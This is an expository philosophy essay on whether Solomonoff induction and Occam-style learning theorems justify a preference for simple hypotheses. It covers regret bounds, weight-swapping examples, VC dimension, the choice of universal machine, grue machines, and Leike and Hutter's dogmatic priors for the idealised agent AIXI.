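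| Input | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 11 |
| Cubic | 9 | 0 | 8 | 1 | 4 | 8 | 11 |

Whether statistical learning theory favours the line over the cubic depends on which class of functions we choose. There are 130,321 polynomials of degree three or less, and 19 of them fit the observations, each with a different output for 0. A good fit from such a large class is weak evidence. There are only 361 straight lines, so a good fit from that class is stronger evidence. But the cubic also belongs to a class of 361 functions, those of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b. If we choose that class, the cubic is the only member that fits, and the theory supports it as strongly as it supported the line.

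This second class looks rigged because its leading terms come from a cubic that someone built to fit the data, but the usual measures of a class's flexibility can't detect this. Rademacher complexity, for example, measures how well a class's members can match random noise, and adding a fixed function to every member doesn't change it. Preferring low-degree polynomials doesn't solve the problem in general either, because they fit some easily programmed functions badly, such as one that rounds its input down to a multiple of ten.

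For Ebtekar and colleagues, the relevant difference between the line and the cubic is which programs we could have written before seeing the observations. We can easily write a program that settles on the line after seeing only that 4 gives 4. A program that settles on this particular cubic before seeing all three observations would have to contain information equivalent to them, which we did not yet have.

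### The information vantage point

They therefore replace simplicity with accessibility, following Schurz's idea that we need to compete only with methods we could use. Information is accessible if a short string is enough to retrieve it. The text of *Hamlet* is a long string, but anyone with an internet connection can retrieve it with a short command, and someone who has memorised the play needs only the words "Text of Hamlet". A predictor that contains next year's sporting results is inaccessible to everyone today. An observer's information vantage point is everything the observer can draw on to retrieve information in this way.

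Formally, the background information q is held in an oracle, an additional input to a universal machine. The oracle could be a snapshot of the web together with the contents of a hard disk. Unlike the oracle in Putnam's argument, it need not decide whether programs halt. The universal prior probability of the data relative to q is the chance that the machine's output begins with the data when it reads a random program and can consult q. If q contains software for another programming language, a program can use that language just by giving the software's address.

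As Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge, any finite q could instead be built into the machine. Their method would then be ordinary Solomonoff induction on a different universal machine. The oracle makes Solomonoff's later view explicit by separating the forecaster's knowledge from the rest of the machine.

How the information is arranged matters. Jorge Luis Borges imagined a library that contains every possible 410-page book. *Hamlet* is somewhere on its shelves, but directions to it would be as complex as the play, so the library makes nothing more accessible. If the librarian put *Hamlet* on an altar, short directions would suffice. Two observers with the same information can therefore favour different hypotheses because they have arranged it differently.

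Storing past data in the oracle is also different from learning from them. If a sequence begins with a million 0s, the universal prior gives a very low probability to a 1 coming next. But if those 0s are in the oracle and a new sequence is starting, the probability that its first digit is 1 stays above some fixed positive number, however many 0s the oracle holds, because the program "print a 1" is as short as before. Starting afresh limits the regret on each new sequence separately, while treating everything as one long sequence gives a better limit on the total regret. The forecaster has to decide whether the past is evidence about the new data or only a source of useful programs.

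### A limit on what a rival can gain

In the earlier theorems, the limit on regret depended on the length of the rival's code, so a rival with a million-bit code could in principle beat the universal prior by a million bits. In Theorem 3 of Ebtekar and colleagues, the limit depends instead on how much information the code contains about the data.

For given data, let S(q) be the total surprise of the universal prior relative to q, in bits. Let S(p) be its surprise if the oracle holds the rival's code p instead, and S(p,q) its surprise if the oracle holds both. The algorithmic mutual information between the rival's code and the data, relative to q, is

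S(q) − S(p,q)

This is the number of bits the forecaster would save by being given the rival's code. The theorem limits the forecaster's regret against the rival to this number plus a constant that depends only on the underlying universal machine. This bound holds for every finite sequence of data, wherever the data came from.

The proof again starts from dominance. A machine with p in its oracle can run p and use its own random input to supply any random digits that p needs. The prior relative to p therefore gives the data at least a fixed fraction of the probability the rival gives them, so S(p) exceeds the rival's loss by at most a constant. The regret is then at most S(q) − S(p), plus that constant, and we can rewrite the difference as

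S(q) − S(p) = [S(q) − S(p,q)] − [S(p) − S(p,q)]

The first bracket is the mutual information. The second is how much q adds for someone who already has p. It cannot fall more than a constant below zero, because a program can always ignore q. Dropping the second bracket gives the theorem.

Suppose the surprise is 600 bits with q, 500 with the rival's code p, and 480 with both. Then p contains 120 bits of information about the data that q lacks, and q contains 20 bits that p lacks. The forecaster's regret is at most the difference, 100 bits, plus the constant. Adding a million random digits unrelated to the data to p would add almost nothing to this limit.

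The theorem is useful only if people can't easily write programs with a lot of information about unseen data, and a further result shows that they cannot expect to. Suppose a 20-bit program uses q and some random digits to write the rival's code. The universal prior relative to q gives that program a weight of about 2^(−20), so the prior includes an average over all the rivals the program might write. The chance of producing a rival with more than 30 bits of information about the data, apart from a constant, is therefore below one in a thousand.

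To apply this result to human designers, Ebtekar and colleagues assume that a computer could in principle reproduce any physical process, including an engineer's thinking. Their argument uses this assumption only for the designers, but it also covers the processes that generate the data. Anyone who accepts it therefore accepts that the world is computable, which Sterkenburg regards as an inductive assumption.

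Theorem 3 also applies only to log loss. If the forecaster has to name each digit and we count the mistakes, then for any forecaster, as before, there is a sequence in which every digit is the opposite of its guess. The rules "always 0" and "always 1" contain almost no information about that sequence, yet one of them makes fewer mistakes than the forecaster by at least half a mistake per round on average.

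### An answer to the circularity charge, or a concession?

Theorem 3 avoids Sterkenburg's charge of circularity because it assumes no source for the data. Ebtekar and colleagues also prove a bound for data generated by a computable measure. In that case, the expected loss relative to q exceeds the lowest possible by at most roughly the length of the measure's description, given q. They consider this the weaker defence because the forecaster's information can limit which rivals the forecaster could have used, but not how complicated the world is.

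The vantage point is still an inductive assumption, because it determines the forecaster's weights before any data arrive. Suppose one observer's oracle makes the line's code ten bits shorter than the cubic's, and another's makes it ten bits longer. After the three observations, the first observer favours the line by about 1,000 to 1, and the second favours the cubic by the same odds. Theorem 3 holds for both observers. The argument now relies on accessibility instead of simplicity, and we can still ask why accessibility should have anything to do with the truth.

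Still, the change restricts which priors are acceptable. We saw that regret bounds alone permit a prior that puts almost all its weight on a million rounds of zeros. For someone with an ordinary computer, accessibility rules this out, because such a prior could lose heavily to predictors that take only a few keystrokes to write. Observers also cannot choose a more convenient vantage point, because their vantage point is the information they actually have.

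Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that functions computed by simple circuits were common among the first living things because molecules easily form such circuits, and that evolution, education and culture have since added to the information we can access. This history may explain why the information available to us helps us learn well, but they acknowledge that it cannot justify expecting the next problem to resemble earlier ones.

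Ebtekar and colleagues reply that every alternative needs an assumption too. This is a good reply to anyone who rejects Solomonoff induction for its assumptions and then recommends another general method as free of them. It has less force against Sterkenburg, who accepts the point and recommends no universal method. It also gives no reason to trust one assumption more than another. For such a reason, Ebtekar and colleagues rely on Theorem 3, which they say guarantees that no realistic alternative is substantially better than Solomonoff induction, though they grant that Solomonoff induction may still predict badly.

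This is a reason to use the method, but it does not establish the epistemic razor. If the function's output for 0 turns out to be 9, a forecaster who expected 0 can say that nobody with the same information could have known to choose the cubic. That would excuse the mistake but not show that 0 was the more likely answer.

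## Whether favouring short programs does any work in the proofs

We can test whether a preference for short programs contributes to the theorems by keeping the hypotheses and changing only their weights. Sterkenburg states both the consistency theorem and the regret bound for any positive weights that add up to at most one, so an example is easy to build.

### Swapping two weights

Suppose a mixture gives the rule "always 1" a weight of 2^(−5) and the rule "one hundred 1s, then 0s" a weight of 2^(−15), because the second rule's code is ten bits longer. The rest, about 97 per cent, goes to a fair coin. A second mixture contains the same three hypotheses, but with the weights of the two rules swapped.

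A fair coin produces a hundred 1s with probability 2^(−100), so after that sequence the coin has almost no weight in either mixture. Both rules fit the data perfectly, so the odds between them are the same as at the start. The first mixture therefore favours another 1 by 1,024 to 1, and the second favours a 0 by the same odds.

| | First mixture | Second mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of "always 1" | 2^(−5) | 2^(−15) |
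| Weight of "one hundred 1s, then 0s" | 2^(−15) | 2^(−5) |
| Probability of a 1 after a hundred 1s | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Total surprise if the 1s continue forever | 5 bits | 15 bits |
| Total surprise if 0s follow forever | 15 bits | 5 bits |

Both mixtures have a total loss of five bits on the first hundred digits, because the two rules' combined weight is the same in both. On the next digit, the mixture that gave it the higher probability loses about a thousandth of a bit, and the other loses ten bits. After that, both predict almost perfectly.

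Both mixtures also satisfy the 1978 theorem. If "always 1" is the true source, the theorem limits the total expected squared error to about 1.7 for the first mixture and 5.2 for the second. If the other rule is the true source, the two limits swap. The theorem guarantees convergence in all four cases, so it gives no reason to prefer the mixture that favours the shorter program.

We can make the same swap in a mixture over all semicomputable semimeasures. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) defines this mixture for any semicomputable weights. The weights are still semicomputable after we swap two of them, so by the representation theorem the altered mixture is the universal prior of some universal machine.

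### The razor that coherence forces

In one weak sense, every Bayesian with infinitely many hypotheses has to favour short programs. The weights add up to at most one, so no more than 1,024 hypotheses can have a weight of 1/1024 or more. Any program longer than all of those must have a weight below 1/1024. The same argument works for any other threshold, however small, so long programs must eventually get little weight. This follows from the rules of probability without any assumption about the world.

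There are 2^n strings of n bits, so if each is the program for a separate hypothesis, their average weight is at most 2^(−n). But this does not constrain any particular program, and a single million-bit program can have a weight of one half if the others share the rest. "Eventually" can also mean beyond the length of any program that anyone will ever write. The swapped mixture obeys this weak razor too, since the razor does not determine which of two hypotheses we actually meet gets more weight.

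The argument does not depend on length either. Suppose we list the hypotheses by alternating between the shortest program not yet listed and the shortest unlisted program of more than a million bits. The second entry is then more than a million bits long, but the weights must still shrink towards zero as we go down the list, as they must on any infinite list. If this shrinking were a reason to favour earlier entries, it would support contradictory preferences, because we can list any two hypotheses in either order.

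Defenders can strengthen the argument by requiring weights that a short program can approximate. They can then apply the inequality Hutter used to argue that the weights 2^(−K) are optimal. If the program for the weights takes 100 bits, a hypothesis whose shortest description takes 1,000 bits can have a weight of at most 2^(−900), up to a constant factor. To give a large weight to a very complicated hypothesis, a forecaster would have to build much of that hypothesis into the rule for the weights.

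This does constrain the weights, but it still allows the swap. The two rules in the example differ by only ten bits, and an instruction to exchange their weights takes more than ten bits because it has to identify both rules. If the lengths of two hypotheses differ by less than the length of the program for the weights, the inequality does not settle which hypothesis gets more weight. The inequality also limits only what a forecaster with simple weights can favour, and a forecaster's inability to favour complicated hypotheses is no evidence that they are false.

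### Whether smaller constants are an advantage

When the shorter rule is true, the limit on surprise is lower for the first mixture than for the second. If the two rules are equally likely to be the source, though, both mixtures lose ten bits on average. The first does better on average only if the 1s continue in more than half of the cases.

A third mixture that split the combined weight equally between the two rules would lose about six bits whichever rule was true. The first mixture loses five bits if the 1s continue and fifteen if they don't, so on average it beats the equal split only if they continue more than nine times out of ten. Someone with no opinion about how often that happens has no reason to risk losing fifteen bits to save one.

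The total weight is finite, so lowering the error bound for one hypothesis raises it for others. The weights 2^(−K) give the lowest bounds to hypotheses with short programs, which helps only if the true hypothesis tends to have a short program.

### The Occam theorem

Computer scientists have had a parallel dispute about learning to classify examples. In probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, a framework Leslie Valiant proposed in 1984, a learner sees labelled examples drawn independently from an unknown distribution. The learner must, with high probability, find a rule that correctly labels most new examples from the same distribution.

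In 1987, Anselm Blumer and three colleagues proved that it is enough to find a fairly short rule that fits the examples. Their theorem concerns what they called Occam algorithms, which Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, define as follows. Given m examples, an Occam algorithm finds, in a reasonable amount of time, a rule that fits them all and has a code of at most

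ℓ^c m^α bits

Here ℓ is the length of the true rule's code, c is at least 1, and α is at least 0 but less than 1. Suppose the true rule takes 10 bits, c is 1 and α is one half. With 10,000 examples, the algorithm may return a rule of up to 1,000 bits. A table of all the labels would take 10,000 bits, so the algorithm cannot succeed by memorising them. Blumer and his colleagues did not require the shortest rule because, for some kinds of rule, finding it is NP-hard, meaning no known method can do it in a reasonable time.

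The proof works by counting. A rule that is wrong 10 per cent of the time fits 182 independent examples with probability 0.9^182, or about five in a billion. There are about 2.1 million codes of at most 20 bits. Even if they all stood for rules that bad, the chance that any would fit all the examples would be at most 2.1 million times five in a billion, or about 1 per cent. If a 20-bit rule does fit, we can therefore be fairly confident in the method that found it. For Occam algorithms, the number of permitted rules grows with the number of examples, but because α is less than 1, the chance that a given bad rule fits falls faster than the number of rules grows.

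Blumer and his colleagues presented this as support for Occam's razor, which they said produces hypotheses that "with high probability will be predictive of future observations". But the calculation uses the length of the rules only to limit how many there are. Judea Pearl wrote of similar results in 1978 that the role of simplicity was "only incidental" and that any other set of hypotheses of the same size would have given the same answer.

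The statistician Cosma Shalizi illustrates this with deliberately complicated rules in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010). He numbers all possible rules and considers only those whose number is m^(m^m), where m is a prime no larger than the number of examples. With 182 examples there are 42 such rules, and the largest number has about 10^409 digits. Yet the chance that one of them with a 10 per cent error rate would fit all the examples is at most about two in ten million, far lower than for the short rules, because there are so few candidates.

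The bound would be the same if we instead drew 42 programs at random from all those a million bits long, before seeing any examples. Almost none of these programs has a much shorter description, so this answers the objection that the original rules are simple because the formula m^(m^m) is short. But probably none of the 42 would fit the examples, and the counting argument doesn't help with that.

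### The anti-Occam argument

In *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor* (2020), the philosopher Daniel Herrmann turns the point about counting into a theorem so similar to the original that, on the same interpretation, it would justify preferring complex hypotheses. His "anti-Occam" algorithm restricts itself to a certain number of the most complex hypotheses, and it needs the same number of examples as an Occam algorithm restricted to that many of the simplest ones. He concludes that learning requires a small enough set of hypotheses and a guarantee that the set contains one close enough to the truth. In his view, that guarantee is an unstated assumption about the hypotheses, and the result depends mainly on it.

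Keinath-Esmail and Louis object to both halves of the argument. A hypothesis can have infinitely many representations, each longer than the last, so there may be no "most complex" ones to choose. An Occam algorithm also does not need the extra assumption that its set contains something close to the truth, because its length limit is never below ℓ, the length of the true rule, and so the set always contains the true rule. Someone who does not know ℓ can start with the shortest rules and raise the limit until one fits the data. A learner who starts with some other small set needs a reason to expect the true rule to be in it.

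Their first objection is that the anti-Occam algorithm applies only to languages with finitely many codes for each set of hypotheses. Shalizi thinks it is a little unfair to call the algorithm ill-defined for that reason. He considers it well-defined but dependent on the choice of representation, just as Occam algorithms are.

The second objection identifies a useful property of searching by length, but other orderings have it too. Keinath-Esmail and Louis acknowledge that any discrete measure with a lowest value would do in principle, and that description length is just a convenient one. Going through any list of all the hypotheses in order will also reach the true one eventually. As with the weights, we have a reason to order the hypotheses somehow, but no reason to expect the true one near the beginning.

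Herrmann also complained that the theorem shows only that Occam algorithms can learn, when it would be more interesting to show that everything learnable can be learned by an Occam algorithm. Raymond Board and Leonard Pitt had proved a partial converse of this kind in 1990. It covers classes of rules that are closed under exception lists, which roughly means that correcting a rule on a finite list of inputs gives another rule in the class. In their version, the permitted length of the answer depended on how confident the learner wanted to be. *On the equivalence of Occam algorithms* (Keinath-Esmail, 2023) removed this dependence.

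So whenever one of these classes can be learned, some method can learn it with fairly short rules. This doesn't show that a method which favours short rules learns better than others. Keinath-Esmail and Louis agree with Herrmann that Occam algorithms provide no epistemic justification for the razor, but they defend the algorithms as a practical way to organise a search when we know little about the answer.

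### A justification for simple classes

In *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg (2024) accepts these criticisms of the argument for simple hypotheses, but defends a preference for simple classes of hypotheses. He measures a class's complexity by its Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane have a VC dimension of three, because they can produce all eight labellings of three points that are not in a row, but no set of four points allows all sixteen.

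VC dimension doesn't depend on how we describe the hypotheses, and it can differ from other measures of simplicity. The sine curves sin(αx) have only one adjustable number, α, but their VC dimension is infinite because we can choose a set of points of any size so that the curves fit every possible labelling of it. A class of only three hypotheses counts as simple, however complicated each one is.

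The central theorem of statistical learning theory is that a class of hypotheses is learnable, in a version of Valiant's sense, if and only if its VC dimension is finite. A class is learnable in this sense if some method will, with high probability, find a hypothesis nearly as accurate as the best in the class, whatever the distribution of the data. The number of examples this takes grows roughly in proportion to the VC dimension. Sterkenburg therefore argues that if we want this guarantee, we have to express our prior knowledge as a simple class, and that the simpler the class, the better the guarantee.

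The words "only if" make this a better argument than the one from Solomonoff's theorem, because they mean that the learning theorem requires simplicity, in the sense of a low VC dimension. A class with infinite VC dimension loses the guarantee, but a mixture is still guaranteed to converge when its weights favour longer programs.

Sterkenburg sets out important limits to the argument. The best hypothesis in a class may still be very inaccurate, and smaller classes are more likely to leave out the good ones. Taken to the extreme, the advice would be to choose a class with a single hypothesis, which would leave nothing to learn. We have to use what we already know about the problem to limit how far we simplify. The theorem also assumes independent examples from a fixed distribution, which Solomonoff's setting does not.

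Most importantly for the razor, the theorem does not favour one hypothesis over another, as the example of the line and the cubic showed. Sterkenburg's argument gives a reason to consider few possibilities, but it doesn't settle whether to expect "always 1" or "one hundred 1s, then 0s".

### Weighted classes and luck

Solomonoff's method considers far too many hypotheses for that guarantee, and relies on weights instead. Learning theorists also use weights when a single simple class would be too restrictive. In a 2025 sequel on regularization, the practice of penalising complexity during learning, Sterkenburg, in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, examines a method that searches a whole sequence of classes. It picks the hypothesis with the lowest sum of its error on the examples and a penalty, which is proportional to

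√((VC dimension − log w − log δ) / m)

Here w is the weight of the class, m is the number of examples and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. For a search over a hundred nested classes with VC dimensions from 1 to 100 and equal weights, Sterkenburg finds that the limit on the extra error is about half what it would be without the penalty if the best hypothesis is in the class of dimension 25. If it is only in the last class, the limit is just a few per cent higher. He follows the statistician Peter Grünwald in calling this reasoning "luckiness", because it offers a large gain if we are lucky and a small loss if we are not.

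The philosopher John Norton argues that appeals to simplicity in induction only stand in for specific facts about the subject. Sterkenburg replies that penalising complexity can be a good strategy even for someone who doubts that the subject is simple. The guarantees for early classes are also strong enough that error on the examples indicates how well a hypothesis from those classes will predict, so an unlucky learner has a good chance of finding out. He does not extend the argument to neural networks that learn well from very rich classes without any explicit penalty.

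Luckiness does not justify Solomonoff's weights, because the possible gain from favouring one hypothesis is no reason to choose a short one. Suppose we raise a hypothesis's weight from 2^(−20) to one half and scale the others down to make room. The limit on our surprise falls by 19 bits if that hypothesis is true, and rises by only one bit if another is. The trade is worthwhile on average if the hypothesis has more than a one in twenty chance of being true. We could make the same trade with any hypothesis, including a million-bit program.

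Among the hundred classes, one with a high VC dimension incurs a larger penalty whatever its weight, because it can fit more patterns by accident. A single hypothesis has no such disadvantage, so when every class contains just one hypothesis, the penalties differ only because of the weights. The computer scientists Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David suggest basing these weights on description length, and initially say that this justifies Occam's razor. They then grant that there is "no inherent generalizability difference between hypotheses", and that the guarantee holds for any weights we choose before seeing the data.

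### What would settle the point

To show that a preference for short programs matters to the guarantees, defenders would need a theorem with an "only if", like the one for VC dimension, stating that a mixture has some valuable guarantee only if it favours short programs. The swapped example rules out such a theorem for convergence and for bounded regret. It also shows why one would be hard to find for any guarantee that depends on a hypothesis only through its weight, since swapping two hypotheses' weights only swaps their guarantees. The theorem would have to identify a disadvantage that long programs have even when their weights are high, without assuming that they are rarely true.

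Evidence could settle the narrower question of whether favouring short programs improves prediction in a particular field. We could choose a programming language in advance, collect many sources from that field, and compare length-based weights with equal or shuffled ones on sources that played no part in the choice. In the example, we would count how many runs of a hundred 1s continue. If 95 per cent did, the first mixture would lose 5.5 bits on average, compared with 6 for the equal split and 14.5 for the swapped weights. A forecaster in that field would then have a good reason to favour the shorter rule, if future runs resemble those in the sample.

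## Whether the choice of universal machine matters

Comparing two rules by program length requires a programming language, and which rule has the shorter program depends on the language chosen. Solomonoff's defenders usually cite the invariance theorem to argue that the choice makes only a limited difference.

### The invariance theorem

Write K_U(x) and K_V(x) for the Kolmogorov complexity of x on two universal machines, U and V. The theorem states that for some number c, which depends on the two machines but not on x,

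|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c, for every x

The proof uses the fact that both machines are universal. Some string t, called a translator, makes U imitate V, so when U reads t followed by any program p, it prints what V would print for p. If p is V's shortest program for x, then t followed by p is a program for x on U, so K_U(x) is at most K_V(x) + |t|. By the same argument, K_V(x) is at most K_U(x) plus the length of a translator in the other direction, and c is the length of the longer translator.

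The argument also works for probabilities. A random input to U begins with t with probability 2^(−|t|), and from then on U behaves like V. Hence, as Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, spells out,

M_U(x) ≥ 2^(−|t|) M_V(x)

McQueen and Müller (2026), in *Realism about the external world*, call this kind of agreement surprisingly strong and compare it with two almost identical coins. If one coin is fair and the other lands heads 51 per cent of the time, a run of n heads is 1.02^n times as probable with the second coin as with the first. This ratio passes 2^1000 after about 35,000 heads and keeps growing. But if the translators between two universal machines are 1,000 bits long in each direction, the ratio between the machines' priors never passes 2^1000 on any sequence. Their total surprises therefore differ by at most 1,000 bits, or a millionth of a bit per digit over a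 billion digits.

### What the constant allows

But 2^1000 is about 10^301, and two quite simple machines can come close to that limit. The following example adapts a construction from *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015). A new machine reads and stores the first 1,000 digits of its input, then runs U on the rest. For each stored digit that is a 1, it flips the digit in the same position of U's output. The new machine is universal because any program for U gives the same output on it when preceded by 1,000 zeros.

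When the input is random, the stored digits are coin tosses, and so are the first thousand digits of output. After Solomonoff's rescaling, the new prior makes 0 and 1 equally likely for each of these digits, whatever came before. It gives a run of a thousand 1s a probability of at most 2^(−1000), while U might give it one eighth. The first thousand digits also don't affect later predictions, because each possible output of U could have produced them with exactly one string of stored digits, and all such strings are equally probable. A forecaster using this machine would learn nothing from the first thousand observations, yet the 1978 theorem applies to its prior as it does to any other.

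We can also build a machine that encodes any string we choose as a single bit, the trick Solomonoff considered inappropriate. If the first digit of its input is 1, the machine prints the chosen string and then copies the rest of the input. If the first digit is 0, it runs U on the rest. This makes the chosen string the simplest of all, even if it records a million coin tosses, and no other string's shortest program grows by more than one bit.

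We can use the same trick to control predictions. Suppose U is the invented machine from the worked example, and we choose the string "ten 1s, then a 0". The new prior of ten 1s is half of one plus half of 0.133, or about 0.566. The new prior of ten 1s and a 0 is about 0.502. The probability that a 0 follows ten 1s therefore rises from 3 per cent to 89 per cent.

These are cases of a general lemma in Leike and Hutter. Mixing a universal prior with any semicomputable hypothesis gives another universal prior, as long as the original keeps a positive share of the weight. That share can be just 1/1024, with the rest going to a hypothesis we choose. Dominance then weakens by a factor of 1024, so the limit on total surprise rises by only ten bits for every other hypothesis. Ten bits looks negligible in the theorems, but it is enough to make a forecaster 99.9 per cent confident of almost anything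 at the start.

Sterkenburg stresses that it matters whether we choose the machines or the sequence first. If we fix two machines and then let the sequence grow, its complexities on the two machines, divided by its length, approach each other. But if we fix the sequence and then choose the machines, the difference between the two complexities "can be literally anything". A forecaster who has a finite record and has yet to choose a machine is in the second situation.

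### Grue as a choice of machine

Nelson Goodman's best-known example of a regularity we should not expect to continue uses the invented word "grue". An object is grue if it is green and examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" imply different colors for emeralds first examined after that date.

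"All emeralds are green" seems simpler because the definition of "grue" mentions a date. Goodman replied that this depends on the words we start with. An object is "bleen" if someone examines it before the date and it is blue, or if nobody does and it is green. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before the date, and otherwise bleen", and would think "green" was the complicated word.

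Neth (2022) argues in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that the choice of universal machine raises the same problem. His Python program for printing endless 0s takes two lines, while his program for printing ten 0s followed by endless 1s takes six. In a programming language with different basic operations, the second program could be shorter than the first.

We can build such a "grue machine" by running an ordinary universal machine and reversing every digit of its output from the eleventh onwards. The grue machine is universal too, since reversing the digits twice restores them. Applied to the invented machine, the change gives:

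| Program | Ordinary output | Output of the grue machine |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | ones forever | ten ones, then zeros forever |
| 00110100 | ten ones, then zeros forever | ones forever |
| 00110101 | ten ones, then nothing more | ten ones, then nothing more |

The two rules have exchanged codes, so a 0 is the likely next digit after ten 1s. Nobody had to add a special program to get this result. The grue machine treats all programs alike, just as "grue" and "bleen" relabel all colours alike.

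If the eleventh digit is another 1, the grue machine's prior quickly goes back to predicting 1s. But we could have built the machine to start reversing after a million digits instead of ten, and this takes few extra bits to specify. The simple code for whole numbers that uses 7 bits for ten uses 39 for a million. So however long a run of 1s has lasted, on some universal machine the rule that ends the run now has a shorter program than the rule that continues it. Neth concludes that without a principled reason to prefer the ordinary machine, Solomonoff's framework gives us no reason to expect a run to continue. He adds that predictions also depend on how we turn a practical question, such as the state of the stock market, into binary digits.

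### What agrees in the long run

Defenders reply that the differences disappear as data accumulate. Whether this is true depends on what is supposed to agree.

The complexities of a sequence on two universal machines differ by at most a constant that is the same for every sequence, whatever its source, but this bound applies to totals rather than to individual predictions. Suppose one predictor gives the true digit a probability of 0.8 in odd rounds and 0.4 in even rounds, and another does the reverse. The probabilities they give the whole sequence so far are equal after every even round and differ by a factor of two after every odd round. Their total surprises therefore never differ by more than one bit, even though their probabilities for the next digit always differ by 0.4.

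If a computable measure generates the data, then by the 1978 theorem both priors' predictions converge with probability one to the true probabilities, and so to each other. The theorem also limits how much they can disagree along the way. Suppose the source has a weight of 2^(−500) on one machine and 2^(−1500) on the other. The expected total squared errors are then at most about 173 and 520. The squared difference between two predictions is never more than twice the sum of their squared errors, so the expected total squared difference is at most about 1,386. The expected number of rounds in which the predictions differ by more than 0.1 is therefore at most about 139,000. Those rounds are a small part of an infinite sequence, but they could include all the data anyone ever collects.

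But the predictions of any two universal priors fail to converge on some sequences. Sterkenburg inferred in his 2016 article, from the constant factor, that the predictions always converge. In his 2026 chapter, he explains that the constant factor implies only the convergence of the geometric average of the probability per digit over the whole sequence. The two alternating predictors meet this weaker condition, since both average about 0.57 per digit.

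Neth considers these exceptions no special problem for Solomonoff, because Bayesian convergence theorems generally allow them. Someone who assumes that the world is computable can ignore them, since every computable source gives them a probability of zero. They still matter to someone who defends the method as optimal without assuming anything about the source, because on such a sequence two forecasters with equally good guarantees may disagree about the next digit forever. Even on computable sources, where the exact priors merge, computable approximations to them can fail to merge.

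### Bad priors for agents

For an agent, whose actions affect what it observes, the choice of machine matters much more. Leike and Hutter study AIXI, Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal agent. AIXI receives observations and rewards, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward under a universal prior over computable environments.

They prove that a badly chosen prior can make AIXI follow any computable policy. The proof uses an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy and gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. By the lemma above, we can give this environment nearly all of the weight and still have a universal prior. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the environment has 99 per cent of the weight. A deviation then has an expected reward of at most about 0.01, so AIXI follows the policy as long as it expects more than that from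 doing so. Because it never deviates, it never finds out that it would not be punished, and the environment keeps its 99 per cent of the weight. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* later extended this "dogmatic prior" to classes of environments that do not contain the mixture itself.

Leike and Hutter infer that there can be no invariance theorem for AIXI. They draw a similar conclusion about a proposed measure of intelligence that averages an agent's rewards over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. A version of AIXI built on one machine can score close to the minimum when the weights come from another. Any computable policy can also score close to the maximum if we choose the machine that sets the weights to suit it.

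Their results about prediction are much milder. A predictor that is 99 per cent sure of a 0 still sees the 1 when it arrives, so a false hypothesis can be refuted, whereas the agent never tests its belief in the imaginary punishment. For deterministic computable sequences, changing the machine changes the limit on the number of errors by at most a constant, and Leike and Hutter conclude that prediction works for any choice of machine. They acknowledge that the theorem does not guarantee fewer than m errors if a machine's shortest program is longer than m bits, as with the machine that ignores its first thousand observations. Arguments that Solomonoff induction fails because of "bad universal priors" often rely on the results about agents, which do not apply to someone who only observes.

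### Letting the machines rank one another

One remedy is to give the machines themselves probabilities. Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (2010) starts from the idea that unnatural computers should be hard to imitate. It studies a random process in which universal machines keep imitating one another. If the share of time the process spent at each machine settled to a fixed value, whatever the starting point, those shares would be natural weights that did not depend on any one machine.

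With only two machines, the idea works well. Suppose an ordinary machine switches to imitating a rigged one with probability 1/1024 at each step, because the translator takes ten bits, and the rigged machine switches back with probability one half. In the long run, the process switches equally often in each direction, so it spends 512 times as long at the ordinary machine as at the rigged one.

Müller proved, however, that no such stable distribution exists over the set of all computers. Restricting the method to a subclass of computers can remove some of the dependence, but then we have to choose the subclass. Sterkenburg quotes his conclusion: "There is no way to get completely rid of machine-dependence". The theorem covers only this process, but Müller conjectures, based on why it failed, that every similar attempt must fail too. The grue machine illustrates part of the difficulty. If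 the translators between it and the ordinary machine are equally long in both directions, a process that moved between the two would spend the same time at each.

### Natural machines

The defenders' proposal to accept only "natural" machines needs an agreed reference for what counts as natural. One option is to require short translators to and from the languages people already use. This would rule out the machine with a million coin tosses built in, because its translator has to contain the tosses. It would also rule out the machine that ignores its first thousand observations, but only because the translators must be short in both directions. An ordinary language can describe that machine briefly, but the machine needs a thousand digits of input before it can imitate anything.

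If all acceptable translators take at most 50 bits, the total surprises of any two acceptable priors differ by at most 50 bits. This bound is reassuring with a million observations but does not help much with ten, since five bits were enough to reverse the prediction in the worked example. The grue machine would probably also count as acceptable, because its translators are short in both directions.

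Leike and Hutter write that there is no answer in sight to the question of which machine is best, and Sterkenburg doubts that Solomonoff's theory could provide one. In the theory, the reason to use its priors is that they are universally reliable. This is true of all of them, so any argument for a "most natural" machine must come from outside the theory. Sterkenburg thinks such an argument would look like an argument for a particular inductive assumption. By the representation theorem, choosing a machine means choosing the weights of a Bayesian mixture, so looking for a natural machine means looking for a correct prior.

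Carnap had faced a smaller version of this problem. By 1952 he had replaced his single rule of prediction with a family of rules, one for each value of a number λ between zero and infinity. After ten 1s, the rule for λ = 2 gives another 1 a probability of 92 per cent, and the rule for λ = 100 gives it 55 per cent. Sterkenburg compares the choice of λ to the choice of machine, but the choice of λ matters less, because some universal machines make a 0 more likely than a 1 after ten 1s and no value of λ does.

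### Averaging over all machines

Young proposes to avoid picking one machine by averaging over all of them. His method, hierarchical Solomonoff induction, gives every universal machine a positive weight and adds up their weighted priors. But he proves that this yields the same set of priors as picking a single machine.

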